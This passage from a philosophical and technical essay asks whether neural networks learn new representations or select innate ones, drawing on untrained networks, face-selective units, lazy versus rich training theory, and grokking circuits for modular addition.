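If random layers contain addition, they also contain a great many other operations in the same sense. This is a problem for a nativist who says that the network had the ability to add all along and that training merely gave it access, much as a trigger makes an innate concept available. Zhong and Andreas also trained embeddings to make one random transformer imitate another. This worked well when the target was narrow, but the error grew sharply as the target's width went from 12 dimensions to 16 and then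 32. The operations in a random network include countless small functions that nobody would have a use for, and the training examples determine which function the network ends up computing.

The training data also determine which token stands for which number. Specifying the order of 199 tokens takes up to log₂ 199! ≈ 1,240 bits, and the random weights contain none of that information. On Rule and Piantadosi's graded measure, the untrained network is like the word processor with 19 unlabeled buttons. It possesses part of modular addition, and the training data supply the rest.

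Random layers are much less useful when a task requires storing a lot of detail. In a test of memory for arbitrary associations, the fully trained network learned 80% of them and the one with frozen layers learned 5%. When Zhong and Andreas trained networks on simple children's stories, a network with frozen layers and about 10 million trainable parameters did roughly as well as a fully trained one with 0.7 million. The stories from the network with frozen layers were mostly grammatical but made little sense. We also don't know whether ordinary training develops the operations that were there at the start or builds different ones, so success with frozen layers doesn't show how a fully trained network learned to add.

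### Faces and numbers in random vision networks

The strongest claims about untrained networks concern vision. In *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, Baek, Song and colleagues (2021) gave random weights to AlexNet, an image-recognition network, and looked for units that responded more to faces than to hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces. Across 100 random networks, they found an average of 250 such units per network among the 43,264 in the last layer that extracts visual features. At their statistical threshold, chance would have produced at most about 43.

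The units also responded more strongly to new faces, including computer-generated ones, than to other objects. They responded less to upside-down faces. They also responded less to faces that had been cut up and rearranged, so they were not just detecting eyes or skin texture. Baek and colleagues then trained an external classifier on the activity of these units, and it learned to tell faces from other images. This decoding result is evidence that the activity carries information about faces. The classifier did about as well with units selective for the other objects, so the information about faces was not confined to the face units.

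Baek and colleagues also found units selective for 39 of 1,000 object classes, including a flower called the gazania. Classes with simple, distinctive shapes tended to have more selective units. This suggests that a random unit can be "face-selective" because it responds to a coarse layout of light and dark that faces share and the comparison objects lack.

Kim and colleagues similarly reported in 2021 that some units in an untrained network respond most strongly to a particular number of items. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* (2021) confirms that untrained networks contain such units and adds that a third of them preferred an empty display. But the preferences of the untrained units clustered at the highest and lowest numbers, while real neurons cover the middle numbers more evenly. The untrained units' responses also varied more than those of units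 in a trained network.

*Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a proposed mechanism in which number units add the activity of units whose response rises with the number of items to that of units whose response falls. Suppose a rising unit responds to one through five dots with 0, 2, 4, 4.5 and 5, while a falling unit responds with 5, 4.5, 4, 2 and 0. A unit that adds them gives 5, 6.5, 8, 6.5 and 5, so it responds most to three dots. Random weights will produce some sums like this even if nothing in the network counts dots.

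Later work has cast doubt on the visual findings. In *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) used a very strict threshold to select units that responded more to one category than to each of the others, then tested those units on separate images. Every trained network they tried had units that passed for faces, bodies and scenes. None of 20 untrained networks, including AlexNet, met the criterion across the three categories. At a looser threshold, some units in the untrained networks passed, but their preferences did not consistently hold on the new images. Dipani and Ratan Murty conclude that training is essential for category selectivity.

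Their strict threshold could have excluded units with a weak but real preference, so the failure at the looser threshold is more informative, and it conflicts with the success of Baek's units on new faces. Both groups used test images from the same collection, but their criteria and their procedures for setting the random weights differed, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Studies also differ in what they call "untrained". In an earlier conference abstract, *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks* (2020), Song, Baek and colleagues used an AlexNet with shuffled weights. If the weights come from a trained network, shuffling them destroys their arrangement but keeps the range of values that training produced. Baek and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing new weights, and they found face units over a wide range of weight sizes.

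### The repertoire and the search

Even if Baek and colleagues are right that some units in an untrained network prefer faces, it is unclear whether this result reflects the network's repertoire or the search. An experimenter who tests 43,264 random units with labeled pictures of faces will probably find some that prefer them.

About one unit in 173 qualified as face-selective, so picking one out takes log₂ 173 ≈ 7.4 bits by Rule and Piantadosi's way of counting. That is less than half of the 16 bits needed to single out the five vowel letters in NETtalk's alphabet. A 7.4-bit choice cannot contain much detail about faces, so if the chosen unit also responds to new faces, the search did not create that response. The correlation between the unit and faces is a fact about the network. But the small number also means that a random unit can easily meet the standard for "face-selective," so meeting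 it requires little information about faces.

The search does make the unit count as a face detector, since the list of face units is in the experimenter's records and nothing in the random network corresponds to it. Later layers receive these units' activity through weights as arbitrary as all the others. The same is true of the latents in a random Pythia model, which come from an even larger search. For the smallest model, an SAE trained on 100 million tokens selects 32,768 directions in a 512-dimensional space, and a language model already trained on English then describes them. The face units and these latents therefore carry information, but Fodor's argument requires representations that the network uses.

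The nativist has a better reply if the animal is born with its own way of picking out the useful cells. Baek and colleagues suggest that random wiring could give a newborn's brain a rough selectivity for faces. If evolution also connected the face-selective cells to the muscles that turn the head, the infant would have a representation of faces, and use it, before learning anything. Newborns' preference for face-like patterns suggests that some process in them does use such information. This representation would be unlearned, but it would depend on the connection as much as on the random cells, and the random networks in these experiments have no such connection.

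Training is also a search, but unlike the experimenter's search, it changes the network. Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on several sets of images. After training on a set with faces added, the network had fewer face units than at the start, but they were more selective on average. After training on images with almost no faces, selectivity fell. They infer that experience sharpens the best of the initial units and prunes the rest. That may be right, but their evidence is counts and averages, which could look the same if the original face units had lost their selectivity and other units had gained it. Deciding between these accounts would require following individual units through training to see whether those that began with a slight preference for faces became the face detectors.

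## Training that reweights fixed features and training that changes them

Baek and colleagues could not tell whether training had sharpened AlexNet's original face units or replaced them. Theorists who study a general version of this problem distinguish lazy training, which reweights features fixed at initialization, from rich training, which changes the features themselves. Lazy training is the closest match in the mathematics of neural networks to the nativist's picture, because the learner starts with a fixed set of features and learns only how much to use each one.

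### Small movements and large ones

Let *f*(*x*; *θ*) be a network's output on input *x*, where *θ* stands for all its weights and *θ*₀ for their values at initialization. As long as the weights stay close to where they started, calculus gives a good approximation:

*f*(*x*; *θ*) ≈ *f*(*x*; *θ*₀) + ∇*f*(*x*; *θ*₀) · (*θ* − *θ*₀)

The gradient here is of the network's output, not the loss. Its entry for each weight is a function of *x* fixed by the starting weights. Training can change only *θ* − *θ*₀, the coefficients of these functions. A network with a million weights then behaves like Papert's perceptron with a million fixed detectors.

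The linear approximation holds for the first few steps of any training run. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (Chizat, Oyallon and Bach, 2018) defines lazy training as training in which the approximation still holds at the end. In rich training, the weights move far enough to change the gradients.

A network with two weights can show both kinds of training. Suppose its output is *f* = *a* · *w*, the target is 1, and both weights start at 0.1. The output starts at 0.01, and the weights grow together until each reaches 1, ten times its initial value. The gradient of *f* with respect to *a* is *w*, so it also grows tenfold. The linear approximation around the initial weights fails badly here, because it predicts an output of 1 when both weights are 5.05, where the true output is about 25.5.

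Now let the output be *f* = *a* · *w* − 100, with both weights starting at 10. The output begins at zero, and the product has to rise from 100 to 101. Each weight goes from 10 to about 10.05, a change of 0.5%. The gradients change by the same proportion, so the approximation is almost exact.

Both networks reach the target, but the difference between them affects features once a unit has several incoming weights. Suppose a unit has two incoming weights that start at (0.1, 0.1), and training raises the first to 1. The unit used to respond equally to both inputs and now responds mainly to the first. If the weights instead start at (10, 10) and training raises the first to 10.05, the unit responds to both inputs almost exactly as before.

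### The tangent kernel and the scale of the output

Very wide networks can be lazy without anyone intending it. Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018), in *Neural Tangent Kernel*, studied how a training step on one example affects the output on another. The effect depends on the neural tangent kernel,

*K*(*x*, *x*′) = ∇*f*(*x*; *θ*) · ∇*f*(*x*′; *θ*).

If *K*(*x*, *x*′) is large, correcting the network's output on *x*′ also changes its output on *x* substantially. The kernel therefore governs how the network generalizes from its training examples. In an ordinary network, the kernel changes during training because the gradients change. Jacot and colleagues proved that as the hidden layers of their networks grow toward infinite width, the kernel approaches a fixed function and stays there throughout training. Training changes each hidden unit's activity less as the width grows, but these small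 changes together still alter the output. The limiting kernel depends only on the network's depth, its nonlinear function and the variance of its initial weights, not on the particular random draw of those weights.

Chizat and colleagues showed that width is only one route to laziness. Take almost any model that gradient descent can train, arrange for its output to start at zero, and multiply that output by a large number *α*. The weights then need to move only about 1/*α* as far to produce the same change in output, which leaves the gradients little opportunity to change. For squared error and a target *y*, training is lazy if

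*κ* = |*f*(*θ*₀) − *y*| × ‖∇²*f*(*θ*₀)‖ / ‖∇*f*(*θ*₀)‖²

is far below 1, where ∇²*f* measures how fast the gradient itself changes. In the two-weight example, ‖∇²*f*‖ is 1 and ‖∇*f*‖² is *a*² + *w*². So *κ* is about 50 when the weights start at 0.1 and 0.005 when they start at 10. A low *κ* guarantees laziness, but a high one does not exclude it.

Chizat and colleagues also compared the two kinds of training on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Widened versions of two image-recognition networks, VGG-11 and ResNet, classified 89.7% and 91.0% of new pictures correctly after standard training. With *α* set to ten million, their accuracy fell to 61.7% and 56.7%. An earlier method that used random features scored 84.2%, so fixed features don't fully explain the drop. The lazy networks did poorly even on their training pictures, which Chizat and colleagues attribute to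 a technical defect in the linearized models that makes them very slow to fit.

So not all neural networks learn new representations. *Geometry-aware similarity metrics for neural representations on Riemannian and statistical manifolds* (2026) compares networks that learned the same classification task from initial weights of different scales. The lazy network kept the mostly random representation it had before training. Many networks fall between the extremes of keeping their initial features and learning new ones, and *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning* (2026) finds that intermediate regimes sometimes generalize best.

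A network can also switch between lazy and rich training. Some researchers interpret grokking, a late and sudden improvement on new examples, as a move from lazy to rich training, though *Explaining Grokking in Transformers through the Lens of Inductive Bias* (2026) finds that this interpretation has limited application. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) hypothesizes that language models are lazy in a late stage of training, when they practice on problems with checkable answers. If so, most of the features that this stage reweights were learned earlier in training, so a lazy learner's fixed features need not be innate.

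### What fixed features cannot learn efficiently

Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, begin with an easy target, a weighted sum *w*\* · *x* of *d* random input numbers, where *w*\* has length 1. A network whose hidden units have fixed random directions can only combine those directions, and if it has at most *d*/2 of them, they leave out at least half the dimensions of the input space. With high probability, its average squared error is then at least 1/4 whatever output weights it learns, compared with 1 for always answering zero. A single trainable unit can change its direction to match *w*\*.

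More random units solve that problem, but their main theorem shows that no practical number is enough when the target is a single unit that outputs max(0, *w*\* · *x* + *b*\*). The inputs *x* follow a standard Gaussian distribution in *d* dimensions, and *W* is a matrix with *k* rows drawn uniformly from the unit sphere. The fixed features are functions *f*ᵢ(*Wx*), with each *f*ᵢ taken from a given family.

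**Theorem.** There are universal constants *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ such that the following holds for every *d* > *c*₁. Suppose that the root-mean-square size of *f*(*Wx*) is at most exp(*c*₂*d*) for every *f* in the family and every *W*. Then there is a *b*\* with |*b*\*| ≤ 6*d*⁴ + 1 such that, for every *w*\* of length *d*³ and any *f*₁, …, *f*ᵣ in the family, with probability above 1 − exp(−*c*₃*d*) over the choice of *W*, if

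E[(Σ *u*ᵢ*f*ᵢ(*Wx*) − max(0, *w*\* · *x* + *b*\*))²] ≤ 1/50,

then

*r* · max|*u*ᵢ| ≥ exp(*c*₃*d*) / (200*d*⁴).

A good approximation needs exponentially many features or exponentially large output weights. The features can be the units of a random network of any depth. The proof adds up units of the same kind as the target to make a wave along one direction of the input space. In many dimensions, a wave in a random direction has almost no correlation with any function chosen beforehand. A modest sum of fixed features therefore cannot approximate the wave well, so there must be at least one unit in the wave that such a sum cannot approximate well either. A second theorem extends the result to kernel methods, but only for some *w*\*.

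The theorem doesn't cover how well gradient descent learns the same target. Yehudai and Shamir cite proofs that it learns single units efficiently, but admit that these usually omit the constant *b*\*. *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* (2019) compares gradient descent with kernel methods more cleanly, using a target without the constant and with a *w*\* of length 1. Under some technical conditions, gradient descent on a single unit needs on the order of *d* log *d* examples. Kernel methods that treat all input directions alike, as Jacot's limiting kernel does, still have an error bounded away from zero when the number of examples is well between *d*² and *d*³, or between any two higher successive powers of *d*.

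In *Neural Networks can Learn Representations with Gradient Descent* (2022), the target depends on the input *x* only through one unknown direction *u*, as *g*(*u* · *x*). The quadratic part of *g* produces a correlation between inputs and targets that reveals *u*. Gradient descent uses this correlation to turn the hidden units toward *u*, after which fitting the rest of *g* is a one-dimensional problem. About *d*² examples are enough, where *d* is the input dimension. In the paper's experiments, random features and the tangent kernel fitted only the quadratic part because they could not turn toward *u*.

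### How features form in rich training

Recent theory describes this turning in more detail. Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, consider networks with one hidden layer and very small initial weights. At first, every hidden neuron is dormant, meaning that its output is too weak to affect the network's errors. Let *r*(*x*) be the target minus the network's current output, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) the contribution of dormant neuron *i*. The neuron's utility is

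*U*ᵢ = E[*f*ᵢ(*x*) · *r*(*x*)],

which is high when its contribution resembles what the output still lacks.

Gradient descent increases the utility of each dormant neuron separately. While a neuron's weights are tiny, they change direction much faster than they grow. Eventually one neuron becomes large enough to affect the output, and the loss drops sharply. The active neurons then adjust to one another until the loss stops falling. This changes *r*(*x*), so the remaining dormant neurons turn in new directions. The loss curve looks like a staircase, with a long plateau before each drop.

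Networks change considerably during plateaus in the loss. *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks* (2026) describes simpler networks, without a nonlinear step, in which the directions settle while the output barely changes, and their strengths then grow one at a time. A neuron can thus become selective for a property during a plateau, before the output makes appreciable use of its activity. That activity becomes a used representation only when the loss drops.

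The training data largely determine which features the neurons learn. Kunin and colleagues trained a network to add numbers modulo 20, encoding each number as a shifted copy of a pattern made of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The network learned the waves in that order. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) likewise derives the order of learning from a matrix that averages over inputs and their targets. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (Tian, 2025) identifies a stage in which each hidden unit independently increases an energy function whose local maxima are exactly the features that emerge.

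Initialization still matters, which gives the nativist view some support. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang et al., 2026) proves for a related network that the initial strength and alignment of the several waves in each neuron determine which one comes to dominate. One could reasonably call this selection. But the initial weights contain those waves only in the sense that any list of numbers is a sum of waves, and training is needed to make one of them dominate.

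The theory is best established for small networks. Kunin and colleagues' proof that their account matches gradient descent covers only diagonal linear networks, in which each input number has its own pair of weights, and holds only as the initial weights shrink toward zero. Corlouer, Semler and colleagues (2026) find in *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* that the noise from small-batch training does not fundamentally alter the staircase, but their networks are also linear. According to *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025), nobody has yet proved that deeper networks follow this pattern throughout training.

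### A changed function or a new content?

A nativist can accept all of this and reply that a changed kernel shows a changed function, not new content. The kernel measures how a correction on one input affects the output on another, not what any state represents. In the rich case of the two-weight network, the kernel *a*² + *w*² rises from 0.02 to 2, yet nobody would say that the network has gained a concept. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, say that work in this field mainly tries to predict coarse aggregate statistics of learning. Such statistics can show that features changed without showing that any of them represents something new.

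The reply is correct, but it also weakens the nativist reading of lazy training. Each fixed function in a lazy network is the sensitivity of the output to one randomly initialized weight. A lazy network that learns to recognize dogs uses a weighted sum of these functions, none of which represented anything at step 0 in the sense Fodor's argument requires. Lazy training therefore fits his claim that learning adds nothing to the stock of primitives, but not his claim that the stock consists of concepts.

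The nativist has a better argument from expressive power. Jacot and colleagues proved that, for inputs of a fixed length and most nonlinear activation functions, the limiting kernel is positive-definite, so an infinitely wide lazy network can fit any outputs on a finite set of distinct inputs. On this view, rich training finds solutions with fewer examples and fewer units, but the fixed features could in principle express all of them. However, this argument depends on an unlimited number of features. A real network with *d*/2 random directions cannot express most weighted sums of its inputs by adjusting its output weights alone, and rich training can enable it to express the one the task requires.

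Whether the resulting feature has a new content depends partly on one's theory of content. Infotel semantics, which Shea applied to NETtalk, ties a state's content to the reason training produced it. Utility is such a reason, since a dormant neuron turns toward a property because responding to it would reduce the remaining error. A nativist who rejects such theories can say that the neuron has only acquired a useful response. Someone who accepts them still has to show which property a particular feature tracks and how later computation uses that feature, and the kernel alone is not enough to determine either.

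## Modular addition: how a network comes to represent numbers on circles

Zhong and Andreas found that layers with random weights can add once training has arranged the embeddings in circles. Researchers can also explain in unusual detail how a network does modular addition when training can change every weight. They worked out the method from the final weights, then looked for it at earlier checkpoints.

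### A late jump in accuracy

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained small transformers to fill in tables. Each table listed the results of an operation, such as addition or division modulo 97, for every pair of inputs. The network was trained on a random part of the table and had to predict the rest. Each number was a separate symbol with no internal structure, so nothing in the input indicated that 5 is one more than 4.

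In one run on division, the network got nearly all its training examples right within 1,000 steps. It barely generalized until about step 100,000, and its accuracy on the missing entries came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Power and colleagues used the term grokking for this jump in test accuracy long after training accuracy has become nearly perfect.

The jump looks like the moment when the network acquires a concept. If it were, its suddenness would make grokking resemble Fodor's triggering. To find out, we need to examine what the network computes internally.

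### Addition by rotation

In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the method a one-layer transformer uses to add modulo 113. The network places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face, and adds them by rotation. The number *n* lies at the angle *ωn*, where *ω* = 2π*k*/*p*, *p* is the modulus, and the frequency *k* is a whole number that sets the spacing between consecutive numbers. The method has four steps.

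1. The embedding turns *a* into cos(*ωa*) and sin(*ωa*), and does the same for *b*.
2. The attention layer, which moves information between tokens, and the hidden layer combine these values according to two trigonometric identities:
   cos(*ω*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*ωa*) cos(*ωb*) − sin(*ωa*) sin(*ωb*)
   sin(*ω*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*ωa*) cos(*ωb*) + cos(*ωa*) sin(*ωb*)
3. For each possible answer *c*, the final weights compute a score:
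   cos(*ω*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*ω*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*ωc*) + sin(*ω*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*ωc*)
4. The network adds up the scores from several frequencies and outputs the answer with the highest total.

The cosine in step 3 reaches its maximum of 1 when *a* + *b* and *c* differ by a multiple of *p*. Full turns of the circle don't change the cosine, so the network never has to subtract *p*.

For example, if *p* = 7, *a* = 5 and *b* = 4, the sum is 9, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7. With *k* = 1, *ω* is about 51.4°, so 5 lies at 257.1° and 4 at 205.7°. The embedding gives (−0.22, −0.97) for 5 and (−0.90, −0.43) for 4. Step 2 gives a cosine of (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22 and a sine of (−0.97)(−0.90) + (−0.22)(−0.43) ≈ 0.97. These are the coordinates of 2, at 102.9°. Below are the scores for all seven answers at this frequency and two others.

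| Answer *c* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *k* = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| *k* = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1.00 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| *k* = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1.00 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| Total | −0.50 | −0.50 | 3.00 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

One frequency is enough to pick out the right answer, but only by a small margin. With *k* = 1, the answer 2 scores 0.38 higher than its neighbors, and with 113 numbers on the circle this lead would shrink to about 0.0015. Each frequency arranges the numbers in a different order, so a wrong answer that scores well on one circle scores badly on another.

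### What the finished network uses

Nanda and colleagues studied a network with one input unit for each of the 113 numbers, 128-dimensional embeddings and a hidden layer of 512 units. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They also applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step.

The trained embeddings had appreciable strength at only six of the 56 possible frequencies, and the later layers made significant use of five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The circle at the sixth frequency carried information about the numbers, but the later layers hardly used it. Other training runs produce different sets of frequencies.

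Nanda and colleagues found ten directions in the hidden layer, a cosine direction and a sine direction for each of the five key frequencies. The formulas in step 2 accounted for 93% to 98% of the variation in activity along them. The researchers tested whether the network relied on these directions using ablation, which means removing part of the activity and measuring the effect. When they removed the ten directions, the loss rose from about 0.00000024 to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 that a network would get by giving every answer the same probability. When they kept the ten directions and removed everything else in the hidden layer, the loss fell by half, apparently because the removed activity was noise.

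These ablations remove a sum without replacing it with another. A replacement would test more directly whether the network uses the representation. But the last step is a simple weighted sum, so we can calculate what a replacement would do. Rotating the activity on each key circle by the angle that corresponds to 1 would move the highest score from *c* to *c* + 1. The output would change in the way the property requires, which is much stronger evidence than anyone has for NETtalk's vowels.

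### The circuit before the jump

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the key frequencies, they defined two measures to look for them at earlier training steps. The *restricted loss* is the loss when the output keeps only the parts that depend on *a* + *b* at the key frequencies. It falls as the adding circuit improves. The *excluded loss* is the loss on the training examples when the output lacks the key frequencies. Memorized answers follow no simple wave pattern, so removing five frequencies should have little effect on them. A rise in the excluded loss therefore means the network is coming to depend on the circuit even for pairs it has already memorized.

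| Phase | Steps | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | Begins to fall | Rises | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

Training loss and test loss both stay flat during circuit formation, so the circuit's development isn't visible in either. Performance on new pairs improves suddenly during cleanup, when weight decay removes the memorized answers that had been interfering with the circuit.

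So the network's behavior changes abruptly, but the circuit grows gradually beforehand. The excluded loss shows that the network was using the circuit on training pairs thousands of steps before it could answer new ones, so dating the representation by the jump would place it much too late. There may be no exact date, because the circuit's contribution grows by degrees and any threshold for having the representation would be somewhat arbitrary. Nanda and colleagues also found that with enough training data, training loss and test loss fall together, so the jump isn't essential to learning the task.

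Both measures use frequencies that the researchers chose by looking at the finished network. The measures can therefore track the growth of circles that lasted to the end of training, but would miss any that grew for a while and then faded. This limits what they can show about competition between frequencies, but does not affect the timing.

### Why the jump comes late

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023) explain in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* why the adding circuit eventually replaces the memorized answers. The training loss rewards high scores for right answers, which generally require larger weights, while weight decay penalizes large weights. A circuit is efficient if it produces high scores with small weights. Memorizing more examples requires larger weights to produce the same scores, whereas the rule for addition needs weights of the same size however many examples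 there are. Above some critical number of examples, the rule is more efficient. The network still memorizes first because it learns to do so faster.

Varma and colleagues predicted from this account an effect they called ungrokking. They trained networks on the full addition table until they generalized, then continued training on a small part of the same table. When that part was well below the critical size, accuracy on the other pairs collapsed to near zero. As the theory also predicted, the strength of the weight decay had almost no effect on the dataset size at which accuracy collapsed. Near the critical size, at least six of 200 new networks settled at middling accuracy, 83% in one case, possibly because neither circuit had become dominant.

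Ungrokking is hard to reconcile with triggering, because these networks kept the adding circuit only while they had enough training examples. But the smaller training set contained no evidence against addition. The network dropped a correct rule because memorizing the answers had become more efficient, so its learning depends on the amount of evidence but isn't much like a judgment about what the evidence supports.

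The theory's weakness is that it depends on weight decay, yet Power and colleagues saw grokking without it in their million-step run. Nanda and colleagues, however, saw no grokking without weight decay or another form of regularization. Varma and colleagues concede that their explanation is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent may itself favor efficient circuits.

In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) also focus on the size of the weights. They find that, plotted against overall weight size, training loss is typically L-shaped and test loss U-shaped. A network that starts with large weights can therefore fit its training data long before its weights reach the narrower range in which it generalizes. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it on algorithmic tasks.

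Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) instead describe grokking as a transition from lazy to rich training, and Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023) attribute it to different biases early and late in training. If the lazy-to-rich account is right, a nativist's learner could do the kind of learning that comes before the transition but not the kind that comes after. But in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied, the new features began to form well before the jump in test accuracy, so even on this account the jump would not mark the transition.

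Grokking does not require a neural network. In *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023) found it in Gaussian processes, a statistical method for fitting curves, and in linear regression, which only learns how much weight to give each input. They also induced it by adding irrelevant inputs to the data. Mallinar and colleagues (2024) report grokking in kernel machines trained on modular arithmetic. Linear regression acquires no new features, so a late jump in accuracy is not evidence that a learner has gained a representation. For modular addition, the evidence comes from analyzing the circuit.

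### Clocks, pizzas and one algorithm behind them

Small changes to the network can lead it to learn a different way of adding. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) call the method of Nanda and colleagues the clock. It requires multiplying the coordinates of *a* by those of *b*. Attention makes this possible because it multiplies information from one token by a weight that depends on another. Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention weights at a constant value, so that the network could only add the two embeddings before the hidden layer. The network still learned circles but used them differently, in a method they call the pizza.

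The pizza starts from the midpoint between *a* and *b*, which lies inside the circle at

cos(*ω*(*a* − *b*)/2) × [cos(*ω*(*a* + *b*)/2), sin(*ω*(*a* + *b*)/2)].

All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on a single line through the center, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The score for answer *c* becomes

|cos(*ω*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*ω*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

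which is the clock's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how far apart *a* and *b* are. In the example with *p* = 7 and *k* = 1, the factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4. For 6 + 3, which also leaves a remainder of 2, it is only 0.22. Numbers on opposite sides of the circle have a midpoint near the center, where all the lines meet and the network has trouble telling them apart.

Zhong and colleagues tested this on a network that adds modulo 59. When they isolated one circle at a time, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores and the clock formula about 75%. Accuracy rose from 32.8% with one circle to 91.4% with three, because pairs of numbers that lie opposite each other on one circle lie closer together on another. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated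 curves.

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue that these are all versions of one algorithm. They model it on the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number by its remainders. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. Each remainder narrows the possibilities to a class of numbers, and the two classes share just one member. The numbers modulo a prime such as 113 can't be divided into smaller classes this way, so McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use approximate classes, sets of numbers that lie close together on one of the circles.

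In the table for 5 + 4, the scores are positive for {1, 2, 3} on the first circle, {2, 5, 6} on the second and {0, 2, 4} on the third, and only 2 belongs to all three sets. McCracken and colleagues prove that the number of frequencies a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. In their experiments, networks with trainable embeddings learned about as many frequencies as this predicts. When the modulus was 66, which does have divisors, the networks tended to learn frequencies that gave exact classes.

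The proofs assume that units respond to their inputs in simple waves. This held well in first layers, but deeper layers of transformers needed additional terms. The proposed algorithm is also very general, specifying that units pick out overlapping classes but not how the network combines the two inputs, which is where the clock and the pizza differ. The findings of McCracken and colleagues are therefore compatible with those of Zhong and colleagues. Laurence and Margolis's idea of a sustaining mechanism fits well here, because two mechanisms can keep a representation of the same sum matched to the inputs.

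### A new primitive or a composite of the input codes?

The case for a composite begins with the embedding. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, studied a family of tasks that includes modular addition and found that the embeddings were memorized lookup tables. For modular addition, each table lists a position on the circle for each input symbol, so the first coordinate could be defined as a weighted sum of the 113 input units. The input units are also enough to define every sum. With *p* = 7, "the sum is 2" means the same as "0 and 2, or 1 and 1, or 2 and 0", and so on through seven pairs. With *p* = 113, the definition lists 113 pairs. A system with the input codes, AND and OR could express the entire addition table without any circle, so in that sense training did not increase its expressive power.

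A position on the circle can be defined as a weighted sum of the input codes, but those codes need not be its parts. When the input is 5, the unit for 5 is on and the other 112 are off, yet the position of 5 on the circle depends on where training has put the other numbers. As with NETtalk's vowel region, codes that are absent can't be parts. The weighted sum therefore describes how the embedding produces the position without listing its parts, and the circle passes the test for primitives, with the same reservation about expressive power.

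The representation of a whole number is more likely to be composite, because the network gives each number a position on each of the five key circles and uses all five positions. If each position represents an approximate class, as McCracken and colleagues propose, the number is a compound of classes and only the positions are primitive. Zhong and colleagues describe the circles more as backup copies, each representing the same number imperfectly. In that case, the five positions repeat the same content and do not combine into new content. Both descriptions fit the scores in the table, and which is right depends on whether a position near 2 means "about here on this circle" or "probably 2".

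The hidden layer's representation of the sum is also not a simple compound of *a* and *b*. In the clock, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 lead to the same point, so the addends can't be recovered from it. In the pizza, the representation keeps some information about them through a factor that depends on *a* − *b*. The addends cause the representation of the sum in both networks, but they are not parts of it, at least in the clock.

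A primitive concept should also be usable for more than one purpose. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) froze the embeddings from networks that had grokked one operation and used them to train new networks on another. Embeddings from addition sped up learning subtraction, and vice versa. Transfer between either of these operations and multiplication made learning worse. The circle is therefore reusable, but only for operations that fit the order of the numbers around it.

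### Does the network represent numbers?

In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models Part II*, Millière and Buckner (2024) note that mainstream theories require a representation to carry information, be used and be capable of error. The circles clearly carry information, and the ablations are evidence that the network uses it. Error needs a standard of correctness, which the training targets provide. When Zhong and colleagues left the pizza network with one circle, it gave wrong answers for some pairs, and it is natural to describe its hidden activity as misrepresenting the sums of those pairs.

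Millière and Buckner conclude from the work of Nanda and colleagues that transformers can learn general rules and are not just tables of memorized answers. This holds for the step that combines two positions into their sum, but the embeddings that supply the positions are still tables.

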